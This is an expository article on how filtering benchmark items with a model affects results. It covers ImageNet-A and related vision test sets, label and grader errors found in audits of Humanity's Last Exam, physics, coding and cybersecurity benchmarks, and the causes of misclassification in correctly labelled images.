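| SigLIP2-g | 1.1 billion | 85.0% | 79.8% | 90.5% |
| PE-G | 1.9 billion | 85.4% | 80.2% | 92.6% |
| MoE-ViE-H | 1.1 billion | 85.1% | 80.0% | 93.2% |

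All of these models learned from billions of captioned pictures. To classify a photograph, a model compares it with a short description of each category and chooses the closest match. The scores are "zero-shot", meaning nobody trained the models specifically on ImageNet's categories.

The top scores are above the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people. This doesn't mean the models are better than people at recognising objects, because when a person's answer differs from the label, the label may be wrong.

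ImageNet-A still magnifies differences between models. From SigLIP-B to PE-G, accuracy rises by about 9 points on ImageNet and 11 on ImageNetV2, but by more than 47 on ImageNet-A. However, ImageNet-A scores no longer stay near chance until a model's ImageNet accuracy passes ResNet-50's 76%. SigLIP-B is about as accurate as ResNet-50 on ImageNet, yet it scores 45.1% on ImageNet-A. One small comparison model in the *MoE-ViE* experiments scores 67.5% on ImageNet and 27.8% on ImageNet-A.

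These models may have different weaknesses from ResNet-50, as Bowman and Dahl's argument would predict, or learning from billions of varied pictures may have made them better at unusual photographs. ImageNetV2 can help separate the two explanations because nobody filtered it with ResNet-50, so a model gains nothing there just by failing on different pictures. PE-G loses 5.2 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, compared with 7.5 for EfficientNet-L2 in Taori's study. This suggests that at least part of the improvement is real.

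The comparison isn't entirely fair to the older networks. They trained on ImageNet pictures, which probably raised their scores on ImageNet more than on any other test. SigLIP-B reached 76% without that advantage, so it may be more capable than ResNet-50, which scored the same.

Teams now also use ImageNet-A when developing their models. Both studies compare training methods partly by their ImageNet-A scores. *Perception Encoder*, for instance, reports that additional training on captioned videos added 1.4 points. Choosing methods this way can raise the score on a particular test more than it raises general ability. Some of the photographs may also be in the training data, since they came from public websites and the training sets contain billions of web pictures.

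Not every recent model does well on ImageNet-A. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models that connect pictures with language. SigLIP2 did best. Versions of OpenAI's CLIP that other researchers had trained further to resist small changes to pixels scored 34.17%, lower than ordinary CLIP. The same kind of training had also failed to help ResNet-50, so this part of the original ImageNet-A findings has held up with much newer models.

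The high scores also don't measure how many failures a new search would find. PE-G disagrees with the label on 14.6% of ImageNet's test pictures. Someone could run the ImageNet-A procedure again with PE-G as the filter model, and PE-G would score zero on the resulting test. Bowman and Dahl point out that this is possible for any model that makes errors.

Jia and colleagues did run a new search, but not among real photographs. They used an algorithm to find descriptions of animals, such as green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day, that would make an image generator produce pictures a classifier gets wrong. Ordinary CLIP identified the animal in only 38.25% of these pictures when choosing from ten animals. The pictures are not natural adversarial examples, because a computer generated them, but they show how much easier it is to find failures with a search aimed at newer models than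 with photographs chosen to fool ResNet-50.

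## Are the kept items model errors or labelling errors?

A filter keeps every item on which the model and the label disagree, so wrong labels are usually more common in the kept set than in the original pool. The size of the increase depends on how accurate the model is.

### Why a better model collects more wrong labels

A *label error* is a reference answer that is wrong, or a question that has no single right answer. Let e be the share of the pool with a label error, and m the model's error rate on the sound items. Assume that the model never gives the same answer as a wrong label. The filter then keeps every label error, which is a share e of the pool, and a fraction m of the remaining 1 − e. So

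share of label errors in the kept set = e / (e + (1 − e)m)

The table works this out for a pool of 10,000 items with e = 5%.

| Model's error rate on sound items | Model errors kept | Label errors kept | Share of label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 500 | 10% |
| 5% | 475 | 500 | 51% |
| 1% | 95 | 500 | 84% |

Every row has the same 500 label errors. A better model makes fewer mistakes of its own, so these errors make up a larger share of the items the filter keeps. They become the majority once the model's error rate on correctly labelled items falls to about the rate of wrong labels.

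Stronger filter models tend to leave a larger share of labelling errors among the kept items. In *Adversarial NLI*, checkers confirmed a smaller share of the apparent errors after RoBERTa replaced BERT. If a hypothetical 5% of ImageNet's labels were wrong, they would account for about a third of the 14.6% of test pictures that Meta's PE-G "fails". Even with ResNet-50, a much weaker filter model, people spent months checking the failures for ImageNet-A.

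A *grader error* occurs when the scoring procedure marks a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct. Wrongly rejected answers accumulate in the kept set, as label errors do. In the bottom row of the table, the model answers 9,405 of the sound items correctly. If the grader rejects 2% of those answers, another 188 items enter the kept set, and the model's 95 real mistakes make up only 12% of it.

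The assumption that a model never matches a wrong label is too strong. A model may have learned from people who make the same mistake as the labeller, or its training data may contain the test's answers. The filter discards items where the model matches a wrong label, so the kept set contains fewer label errors than the formula predicts. The discarded items are still in the full test, where the model's wrong answers count as correct.

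### How Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created *Humanity's Last Exam* to replace academic tests on which leading models already scored over 90%. Experts around the world wrote questions that had a single, easily checked answer and that a quick internet search could not answer.

The exam took only questions that leading models had failed, so more than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review. Graduate-level reviewers gave feedback on these, then organisers and expert reviewers decided which to accept. Readers could report problems with the public set of 2,500 questions after its release.

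About 19% of the attempts got past the models. If 5% of all attempts had a wrong reference answer, that would be 3,500 questions, equal to 27% of the number that went to review. This is a rough illustration, because question writers may have tried several versions of the same question. But the reviewers could easily have faced many faults, in questions that few people can answer.

Phan and colleagues also found that models gave wrong answers with high confidence, which they took as a failure to recognise uncertainty. But some of those confident answers may have been right.

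Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, rechecked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, while several leading models tried the question eight times. The team's own experts then made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and repaired 1,143. The other 689 remained uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or the checkers lacked the specialist knowledge to decide.

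In some of the 1,143 repaired questions, only the worked solution was faulty, which doesn't affect a model's score. The scores allow a rough estimate of how many questions had a faulty text or answer. On the questions whose text or answer the team changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%. On the full set of text-only questions, it rose by about 10 points, from 33.4% to 43.3%. If its accuracy on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 10/38 of the set, or about 26%. The same calculation with the published scores of six other models gives between 24% and 29%.

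One of the corrected questions describes a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements, and asks where the damage is. The original answer was the reticular formation, but the correct answer is the midbrain, where the nerve's nucleus lies. A model that answered "midbrain" would have been marked wrong, and questions had to be ones that models got wrong to be included in the exam.

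The repairs also reduced the gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its actual accuracy on the changed questions, from 63 to 28 points by the exam's own measure. Much of the model's apparent overconfidence on those questions therefore came from errors in the answer key.

Models also proposed repairs, which creates some risk of circularity. If a model's answer influenced the new reference, other models that tend to answer similarly would score higher. Zhai and colleagues gave experts the final say and treated the models' answers only as supporting evidence. An important strength of their review is that they examined every question, including those that models had got right.

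### What physicists found in the rejected answers

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined six physics tests in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* They had noticed that physicists found the latest models much more capable than the test scores suggested.

Three of the tests draw on existing exercises and exams. UGPhysics covers undergraduate physics, PHYBench goes up to Physics Olympiad level, and PRISM-Physics contains advanced problems. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory), and CritPt (research-level physics).

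On four of the six tests, physicists reviewed only questions where the grader had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, as wrong. The model had up to five attempts on PHYBench and HLE-Physics and one on the other two tests. Reviewers attributed each failure to a flawed question or reference answer, a grader error, or a model error.

| Test | Questions | Rejected and reviewed | Label errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
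|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| All four | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

On the three tests that draw on public material, 4 of 152 cases were model errors. Across all four tests, 12 of 250 cases, or about 5%, were model errors.

PHYBench and PRISM-Physics have many grader errors because their graders are rule-based. In one PHYBench problem, a rope holds three balls together while a fourth rests on top of them. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the rope's tension as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball, and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grader compares how formulas are written, so it gave the model no credit.

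The label errors vary more. One PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's time of flight and offers 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds, but gives no distance or timing data from which to work it out. An HLE-Physics question about the angles between stars asks for the value of

(1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄)

and has −√2 as its reference answer. A cosine is never more than 1, so this ratio can't be negative. The model's answer was 2 − √2, and the reviewer found that the question's author had the right formula but had made a slip in the final arithmetic.

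The reviewers were physics PhD students who saw the reference answer, the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have biased them in the model's favour. Two people reviewed 196 of the questions and chose the same category for 71% of them. In 34 of the 56 disagreements, both reviewers agreed that the model was not at fault and differed only on whether the question or the grader was. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the model was wrong. Even if all 22 had been classified as model errors, the total would be at most 34 of 250, or 14%. Disagreement among reviewers therefore can't overturn the main result, though a shared bias could.

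Requiring five failures also raises the share of label errors among the kept items. A model that makes occasional mistakes will usually succeed at least once in five attempts, but if the reference answer is wrong, every correct attempt is marked as a failure. In the formula, m is then the chance of failing all five times, which is much lower than the chance of failing a single attempt. When Ansari and colleagues later tested GPT-5.6-Sol on the 116 HLE-Physics questions that remained, it failed about 21% of single attempts, although the review had found only 8 questions where the model itself was wrong on every attempt. So most of the questions it *always* failed were faulty, but it also made many mistakes on the others.

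### Why the corrected score may be too high

In its review of HLE-Physics, the team deleted 86 of the 202 questions because they had label errors. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over four attempts rose from 47.3% on the original set to 78.7% on the remaining 116 questions.

Those deletions can account for the whole rise. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions equals about 95.5 correct answers. If all of those were on the 116 remaining questions, deleting the other 86 would by itself have raised the score to 82%.

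Other models' scores rose similarly. Anthropic's Fable 5 went from 47.0% to 75.7%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 41.0% to 64.9%, and Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, from 24.3% to 38.8%. So hardly any model had been earning credit on the deleted questions. Wrong reference answers would explain this, but so would very hard questions. The case against those 86 questions therefore rests on the physicists' judgement.

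Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after the review come from different sets of questions. But they say they weren't simply deleting the model's failures, because the model had often solved a deleted question whose reference answer was wrong.

This reply doesn't cover the questions nobody reviewed. Of the 116 that remained, GPT-5.6-Sol had received credit for 104 at least once during the audit run. Some of those may have a wrong reference answer that the model matched, and the grader may have accepted some wrong answers. Reviewing only rejected answers can find mistakes that hurt the model, but it leaves mistakes in the model's favour in the score. For example, if the model's credit was undeserved on 6 of the 104 questions, the corrected score would be about five points too high.

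Graders do make such mistakes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audits nine tests in which a system must apply written rules to a case. In one, an office assistant has to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai wrote replies with the right totals but the wrong verdict on the budget, and the grader gave these replies full marks. Another test requires gaps of no more than one hour between scheduled requests, but its grader accepts gaps of up to 24 hours.

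They also found a tax calculation in which two faults cancel out. Alice should get a $2,000 allowance for herself and another for her father Bob, who depends on her. The reference program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out, so its total is still the correct $4,000, and comparing final answers would not reveal the faults.

CMT-Benchmark gives better evidence for the physicists' conclusion. Experts reviewed all 50 of its questions, whether or not a model had answered them correctly. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 of those and deleted the other. GPT-5.6-Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader. Only one question was removed, so deletion explains almost none of the gain. The repairs still depend on expert judgement, but the experts could also find faults that had helped the model.

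For CritPt, the physicists had no access to the official answers, so they solved the questions themselves. They reviewed 56 of the 70 questions and kept 54. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 87.5% on those 54, compared with a published score of 32.3% on all 70. It scored 82.6% on the 56 before any were reworded. The choice of questions explains little of the gap, because even if every published success had been on those 56, the published score on them would have been only 40%. Most of the gap must therefore come from the reference answers, the grading or the way the model was run. The team could not tell how much each contributed, because the published results don't show which questions the model got right.

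### Why other audits found fewer faults

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it no longer considered SWE-bench Verified a good measure of its best models. The benchmark has 500 programming problems from real software projects and uses automated tests to check whether a model's code solves each one. According to Moen (2026), OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found that 59.4% had flawed tests. Some of the tests require a particular implementation, and others check functions that the task never mentions.

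The Decoder, a news site, mistakenly applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, although the figure covers only the 138 problems selected for the audit. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share is higher if the other 362 problems also contain flaws, but we can't determine how much higher from an audit of the 138.

OpenAI found that several leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. A model that has memorized a leaked fix can pass a test that requires an unstated detail, while a model that solves the problem in its own way fails. The flawed problem then appears only in the second model's list of failures.

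OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, the test it had recommended as a replacement. It reports that the pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 5% of the problems were faulty and no model could pass them, they would have made up about 7% of the failures at the start of that period and 25% at the end, without any change to the test.

A cybersecurity audit found a much lower share of faults. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on 48,662 questions from eight tests. They flagged a question when at least half of the models that gave a readable answer chose the same one and it differed from the reference. They then had GPT-5.4 check 998 of the 1,140 flagged questions by searching official databases and other authoritative sources.

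The reference answer was wrong and the models' answer was right in 238 cases, or 23.8%. The reference was right in 653 cases, both were wrong in 16, and the remaining 91 were uncertain. People checked 50 of these verdicts and confirmed 46. One of the wrong reference answers gives the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data as 60 bytes. Most models had answered 52.

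The 23.8% is the share of flags that were correct, not the error rate of the eight tests. If 5% of the labels in a pool are wrong, the formula gives a kept set with 26% label errors when the filter model fails 15% of the sound items, and 95% when it fails 0.3% of them. The cybersecurity and physics results could therefore differ this much even if the original questions were equally good.

The original questions probably weren't equally good, though. At least 86 of the 202 HLE-Physics questions (43%) had label errors. Those questions had already been filtered once, because the exam's organisers kept only questions that earlier models failed. Selecting the ones GPT-5.6-Sol failed was a second round of filtering. Many cybersecurity questions, by contrast, have answers that anyone can look up in a public database.

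How likely a kept item is to be mislabelled also depends on the filter models. GPT-5.6-Sol was one of the strongest models available, while the cybersecurity group included several small ones. Agreement among half of that group is weaker evidence against the reference answer than it may seem, because models often share mistakes, as the comparisons of image classifiers showed. OpenAI's selection falls somewhere in between. It used an older model, and "not solved consistently" includes problems that o3 solved in some of its runs, so more of the failures were probably model errors.

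The audits also counted different things. The physicists' 95% includes correct answers that the grader rejected, and label errors alone come to 57%. The 23.8% covers only wrong reference answers. Berriche and colleagues dealt with scoring faults separately, some of them severe. One test stopped recording a model's response at the first line break, which for one model came before it gave any answer. That model scored 0% with this setting and 85.9% without it.

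The standard of proof also differed. A physicist could blame a question for omitting a necessary assumption, but the cybersecurity checker needed an authoritative source and recorded the case as uncertain if there was none.

### How to tell the two kinds of error apart

Grader errors are the easier kind to isolate, because a researcher can correct the scoring without changing the model's responses. Xiao and Cai did this with 96 tax questions. The original grader deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million and rejected it, although the reference answer was $259,487. Correcting the scoring, with the responses and reference answers unchanged, raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

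Planting correct answers in unusual forms tests whether a grader is too strict, and planting deliberately wrong ones, like the reversed budget verdict, tests whether it is too lenient.

Finding label errors usually requires someone to solve the question again, preferably before seeing either the reference answer or the model's. The physicists who reviewed CritPt and CMT-Benchmark had to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. Phang and colleagues found low agreement among people on the items AFLite kept. Such disagreement is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show which answer is right. Reviewers also need to be able to leave a case undecided, or they will have to classify every ambiguous question as a model error or a labelling error.

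Some label errors can be found without a model or an expert. Xiao and Cai found 60 groups of identical inputs with different labels among the 11,545 test items in PolicyGuardBench. A system that always gives the same answer to the same input must therefore disagree with the labels at least 61 times. Finding these conflicts doesn't show which labels are correct.

Reviewers should still check some accepted answers. If they drew 60 at random and found every one correct, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all accepted answers are wrong. Those 60 would be a modest addition to the 250 rejected answers that the physicists reviewed.

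After the physicists' corrections, Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol still gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. One asks for the sum of three numbers that describe the symmetry of certain diagrams. In all four attempts the model correctly found 48, 16 and 128, but then added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 instead. In another, about sodium light passing through two slits, it used the one wavelength it was told to leave out. These are natural adversarial examples, at least if it is enough that physicists judge them correctly.

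## Why do correctly labelled images still fail?

Wrong labels explain little of the difficulty of ImageNet-A. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) had ten volunteers draw a box around the labelled object in each of its 7,500 photographs. The volunteers left out 127, for example because they couldn't find the labelled object or because the picture also showed an object from another category. They knew each label in advance, which makes an object easier to find, so they probably kept some doubtful pictures. But the great majority of the pictures do show the labelled object, and ResNet-50 still misclassified them.

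### Patterns in the mistakes

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described the mistakes they saw. Networks apply some labels too broadly, labelling bicycles and plain circles as tricycles, or keyboards as digital clocks. They seem to rely heavily on colour and texture, as with some of the dragonflies. They also associate a category with things that often appear near it, so they may label a feeder as a hummingbird, snow as a shovel, or a dumpster as a garbage truck. Other errors look erratic. For different frames of a swimming alligator, the predictions included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

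These explanations come from looking at pictures rather than from controlled tests. If a network labels a snowy scene "shovel", the snow is a likely cause, but confirming this would require changing only the snow. The team's own experiments had already weakened the texture explanation, since training on repainted pictures barely helped.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) tested the feeder explanation in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They looked for features inside a ResNet-50 that raised its score for "hummingbird" and found one that responded to feeders. This makes sense because a feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training pictures, and part of one in another 15%. The team then searched the web for photographs of feeders without a hummingbird, and four ImageNet classifiers labelled their examples "hummingbird". Some of these pictures showed bees on the feeder,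 so the correct label "bee" was available.

The team found 322 such features across 233 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They used the network's own features to find the test photographs, so while the result shows that a feeder can be enough to cause the error, it doesn't show how often feeders cause it or how many of the failures in ImageNet-A have this kind of cause.

### Cropping out the background

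Li and colleagues suspected that backgrounds mattered more generally. Compared with ordinary ImageNet pictures, those in ImageNet-A had smaller objects, more clutter and stranger settings, such as a stingray lying on the shore. The team took 100 of the ImageNet-A pictures at random and used a method that highlights the parts that contribute most to a network's answer. In about 70% of the pictures the network got wrong, the highlighted area didn't overlap with the object.

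They then cropped each photograph to the volunteers' box and tested the same networks again.

| Network | Full photograph | Cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.2% | 38.0% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% |

ResNet-50's gain is hard to interpret on its own because, as a filter model, it started at zero and its score could only go up. But ResNeXt-101 was not a filter model and still gained 29 points, so most of the effect must be real.

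Cropping removes background and also enlarges the object, because the network scales the cropped picture up to its usual input size. To separate these effects, the team tested ResNet-50 on crops that kept the object at about its original size. It scored 16.9%, so removing the background accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gain and enlarging the object for the rest. Without cropping, a ResNet-50 that took in pictures of 800 by 600 pixels instead of 224 by 224 scored only 3.9%, so extra pixels alone helped much less.

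In the same experiment, better framing stopped helping for the 2,140 photographs in which the object already stretched across more than half the picture. ResNet-50 got only 11.9% of these right after cropping, and 13.8% when the team doubled the input size, so neither a small object nor a large background can be the main problem in them.

Li and colleagues built *ImageNet-A-Plus* to test recognition alone. From the cropped set, they removed photographs in which the object was extremely small and those that ResNet-50 could recognise after cropping. They then trimmed the original versions of the remaining photographs until the object took up about as much of the picture as is usual for its category in ImageNet. The resulting set has 3,286 photographs.

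ResNet-50 scores zero on this set by construction. Trimming the same 3,286 photographs raised ResNeXt-101's score from 5.2% to 13.4%, and raised the score of a version of EfficientNet-B7 trained with perturbed pictures as additional examples from 35.5% to 49.6%. Two people scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600, though they aren't typical viewers, because they had practised on the 200 categories and passed a qualifying test that two other volunteers failed. The best network still scores almost 30 points lower than they did, and the background can't easily explain this gap. Li and colleagues attribute it to partly hidden objects, poor image quality and unusual angles.

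### Zooming in

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, varied the framing without using boxes drawn by people. They resized each image to 36 scales and, at each scale, cropped a square around each of nine points, which gave 324 views. An image counted as solvable if the network classified at least one view correctly.

By this measure, ResNet-50 rose from 0.2% to 66.7% on ImageNet-A. AlexNet reached 42.2%, and CLIP rose from 71.3% to 98.5%.

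These figures greatly overstate accuracy because the correct label is used to choose the view. With 200 categories, 324 independent random guesses would include the right one about 80% of the time. ResNet-50 scores lower because it tends to give the same answer for similar views. So we can't conclude that it recognises two-thirds of the objects when given a good view of them.

Taesiri and colleagues also tried rules that don't need the label. Enlarging every photograph and keeping the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 14.6%. Taking its most confident answer across all the zoomed-in views raised it to 16.1%. The number of tries doesn't explain this gain, since averaging the answers from ten standard crops gave only 1.0%. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, however, this second rule lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.8% to 73.2%.

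Zooming to the centre works because the objects in ImageNet-A tend to be small and near the middle. A network could therefore improve on this test by learning to focus on the centre, without getting better at recognising unusual objects. Taesiri and colleagues warn that this could affect how people interpret progress on the test. Zooming to the centre lowers CLIP's score, however, and the researchers suggest that CLIP may already do something similar internally.

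*ImageNet-Hard* was built from pictures in ImageNet-A and several other test sets, using only those that CLIP got wrong in all 324 views. It contains 10,980 pictures, after students checked the doubtful ones. Very few of them can be from ImageNet-A, because CLIP failed on every view of only about 116 of its photographs. Some of the others are sketches or have artificial fog or noise, so not every picture in ImageNet-Hard is a natural adversarial example.

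EfficientNet-L2 scored 39.0% on ImageNet-Hard, compared with 88.4% on ImageNet, though an estimated 14.7% of ImageNet-Hard's labels are still faulty. The set's difficulty also largely reflects the particular weaknesses of CLIP, the model used to filter it. A version of CLIP that takes larger images scored 2.0%, while ResNet-50, a much weaker model on most of the source datasets, scored 14.7%.

### Changing size, position and background separately

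Small objects in real photographs often appear with clutter and in odd settings, so it is hard to tell whether size, clutter or setting causes an error. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) separated these factors in *Corner Cases* by making composite pictures. They cut the object out of an ImageNet picture, used a program to fill the hole, and pasted the object at a chosen size into the centre or top right corner of either its own background or one from another picture.

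The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that scored 80.2% on the original pictures.

| Object's share of the picture | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 72.4% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |
| 9/64 | 62.2% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
| 1/16 | 45.8% | 36.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% |

Shrinking the object to a sixteenth of the picture lowers accuracy by 34 points, even when it stays in the centre of its own background. Changing the background lowers accuracy by another 34 points at that size, but by only 17 when the object fills a quarter of the picture. Position matters least. A strange background therefore does the most damage when the object is small, which fits the combination that Li and colleagues noticed in ImageNet-A.

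Further training can fix much of this. After Fatima and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on composites of every type, it scored 54.5% in the hardest setting. Further training on ImageNet-A itself had not helped ResNet-50, but the composites provided hundreds of examples per category, all with the same few problems. The network may also have learned to find the pasted rectangle, which real photographs don't have.

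### A missing concept or a poor view

These experiments suggest two explanations for a failure. The network may not have learned to recognise the object well enough, so it would fail even if the picture were well framed. Or it may have learned to recognise the object, but fail because the object is too small in the picture or surrounded by too many distractions.

Cropping the picture fixes a quarter of ResNet-50's failures on ImageNet-A, so a poor view of the object explains at least a sizeable minority of them. The share could be higher, because a tight crop also removes useful context and can't add detail that is missing from a tiny object. But ResNet-50 still gets some large objects wrong after cropping, and there is a gap between people and networks on ImageNet-A-Plus. Both are good evidence that ResNet-50's concepts are often too narrow as well.

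Neither explanation fully accounts for the hummingbird feeder. A classifier that labels a feeder "hummingbird" may recognise hummingbirds well, but its concept of a hummingbird is too broad. Reframing the image won't help if the feeder is the only thing in it.

Hendrycks and colleagues called the failures "blindspots", a word that best suits cases where the network lacks the concept. It then needs different training or a different design to recognise the object at all. If the problem is the view of the object, locating the object first may be enough. Li and colleagues tried this with a detector built on ResNeXt-101, which scored 22.3%, compared with 7.4% for the plain network on pictures of the same size. The plain classifier still gives its users the wrong answer, so the weakness is real in practice.

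A poor view of the object could also partly explain why failures transfer between models. ImageNet classifiers commonly shrink a photograph and keep a square from the centre, so different networks lose the same detail from the same small objects. They could then fail on the same images even if they had learned quite different things about the objects.

### Paired questions in NaturalBench

Many newer models answer questions about a picture in words, so they can also be right or wrong because they rely on what is usually true instead of on the picture. If a test asks whether there is a black giraffe, a model can answer "no" without using the picture, since most giraffes are brown. *NaturalBench* (2024) uses pairs of real photographs to prevent this.

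Its makers searched collections of captioned photographs for pairs that CLIP and similar models matched with the wrong captions. ChatGPT then wrote questions that have different answers for the two pictures, and two people had to agree on each answer. Every test item has two pictures and two questions, arranged so that the answers alternate:

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | yes | no |
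| Question 2 | no | yes |

A model gets the group point only if all four answers are right. A model that ignores the pictures gives the same answer to a question both times, so one of those answers must be wrong. Random guessing has a 1 in 16 chance of getting the point, or about 6%.

People earned credit for 92.1% of the groups, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 39.6%. Among models from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.3% and OpenAI's o3 scored 55.1%. Newer systems may well have narrowed the gap.

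The group score also makes that gap look larger than it is on single questions, where o3 was right 86.1% of the time and people 97.5%. If o3 answered four questions independently at 86.1% accuracy, it would get all four right about 55% of the time, which is almost exactly its group score.

*NaturalBench* says that it doesn't target any particular question-answering model. But many of the open models it tests, such as LLaVA-1.5, process images with a version of CLIP, so they may have inherited the weaknesses in CLIP that were used to find the pairs.

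Many models also tend to give one answer, such as "yes", whatever the picture shows. To measure this effect, the makers adjusted the cut-off between the two answers for each group so that the model had to give each answer exactly twice. GPT-4o's group score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. The adjustment makes the test easier, raising the score for random guessing to about 17%, and it can't be used on a single question about a single picture. But the 35-point rise suggests that GPT-4o often detected the difference between the two photographs and still gave the wrong answer.

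## How common are the failures?

Accuracy on a filtered set doesn't show how often a model fails. If the filter removes every photograph that ResNet-50 classifies correctly, ResNet-50 scores zero on the rest, whether its failures made up half of the candidate pool or one picture in a million.

The yield is the number of failures divided by the number of inputs examined to find them. It gives some indication of how common failures are, but only in the pool those inputs came from. In the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, about one hypothesis in 12 was a confirmed error, but every hypothesis came from a paid writer trying to fool the model.

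### The dragonfly photographs

For one category of ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues published the number of photographs left after each step.

| Step | Photographs left | Share of the download |
|---|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 | 100% |
| ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| Cap on repeated confusions | 1,452 | 1.8% |
| Choice by hand | 80 | 0.1% |

The true share of failures can hardly be much below 0.1%, and it could be many times higher. The students stopped at 80 photographs for lack of time, and the team says they could have selected hundreds more. Another 300 would have raised the share to about 0.5%. Before that, a cap of 15 photographs for each wrong label had removed 7,473 photographs, regardless of their quality. If ResNet-50 had mistaken 2,000 dragonflies for the same thing, only 15 of them would have reached the shortlist. Even if people disagree with the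 label on a tenth of the final 80, as they do in ImageNet-A as a whole, 72 valid failures remain.

The 11% also contains errors in both directions. Photographs with the wrong tag, or with an insect too small or blurred for anyone to recognise, pass the filter and raise the figure. The filter's strictness lowers it, because a photograph passed only if two networks misclassified all ten crops, whereas an ordinary user gets one answer from one network. Nobody has published how large either effect is, so we can't say which is larger.

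A random audit could replace the cap and the hand selection. Someone would draw, say, 400 of the 8,925 photographs at random and ask people to name the animal without showing them the tag. If people recognised a dragonfly in 240 of them, or 60%, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. The share of the download that is both recognisable and misclassified under the strict rule would then be about 6.6%, probably between 6.0% and 7.1%.

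To learn how often a user would see a failure, the audit would also have to replace the filter by sampling from all 81,413 photographs and recording the single answer ResNet-50 normally gives. The result would still apply only to dragonflies on iNaturalist, where people choose what to photograph and upload. Pictures from security cameras or children's books could have a very different failure rate.

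### When the selection relies on a noisy score

ImageNetV2, the repeat of ImageNet, looks like a better source for a failure rate, since nobody used a model to pick its pictures. Classifiers were about 11.7 points less accurate on the new pictures than on the old ones, but this drop may overstate how much more often models fail on new photographs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that only about 3.6 points of it, give or take 1.5, remain when the comparison uses equally clear pictures.

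The ImageNetV2 team tried to make the new pictures as clear as the old ones. They showed each candidate to about ten online workers, who ticked the pictures that showed the named object. The share of workers who tick a picture is its *selection frequency*. For each category, the team then chose new pictures whose selection frequencies had the same distribution as those of the old ones. But ten workers give only a rough estimate of how clear a picture is, and choosing by that estimate favours pictures that scored well by chance.

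Suppose the candidates are 200 clear pictures, each of which 90% of people would tick, and 800 unclear ones, each of which 60% would tick. Ten people look at each picture, and only pictures with at least nine ticks are kept. About 147 of the clear pictures pass. An unclear picture has less than a 5% chance of passing, but there are 800 of them, so about 37 get through. On average, about 94% of the people who looked at these 184 pictures ticked them. If ten new people look at each one, the average falls to about 84%, because the unclear ones passed by chance.

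Suppose the old test contains only clear pictures. Those with at least nine ticks average about 95% when first measured and 90% when measured again. The two sets seemed equally clear when the makers matched them, but the new set is actually six points less clear.

Engstrom and colleagues found this pattern when they had 40 people rate each picture. The ImageNetV2 paper had reported average selection frequencies of 71% for the original ImageNet pictures and 73% for its own. The new ratings were 85.2% and 80.7%, which put ImageNetV2 4.5 points behind. Both averages were higher partly because the team screened its workers more strictly, but the workers couldn't tell which test a picture came from, so this is unlikely to explain the reversal. When the team repeated the matching on the original data with five ratings per picture instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as one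 would expect if noise in the ratings was responsible.

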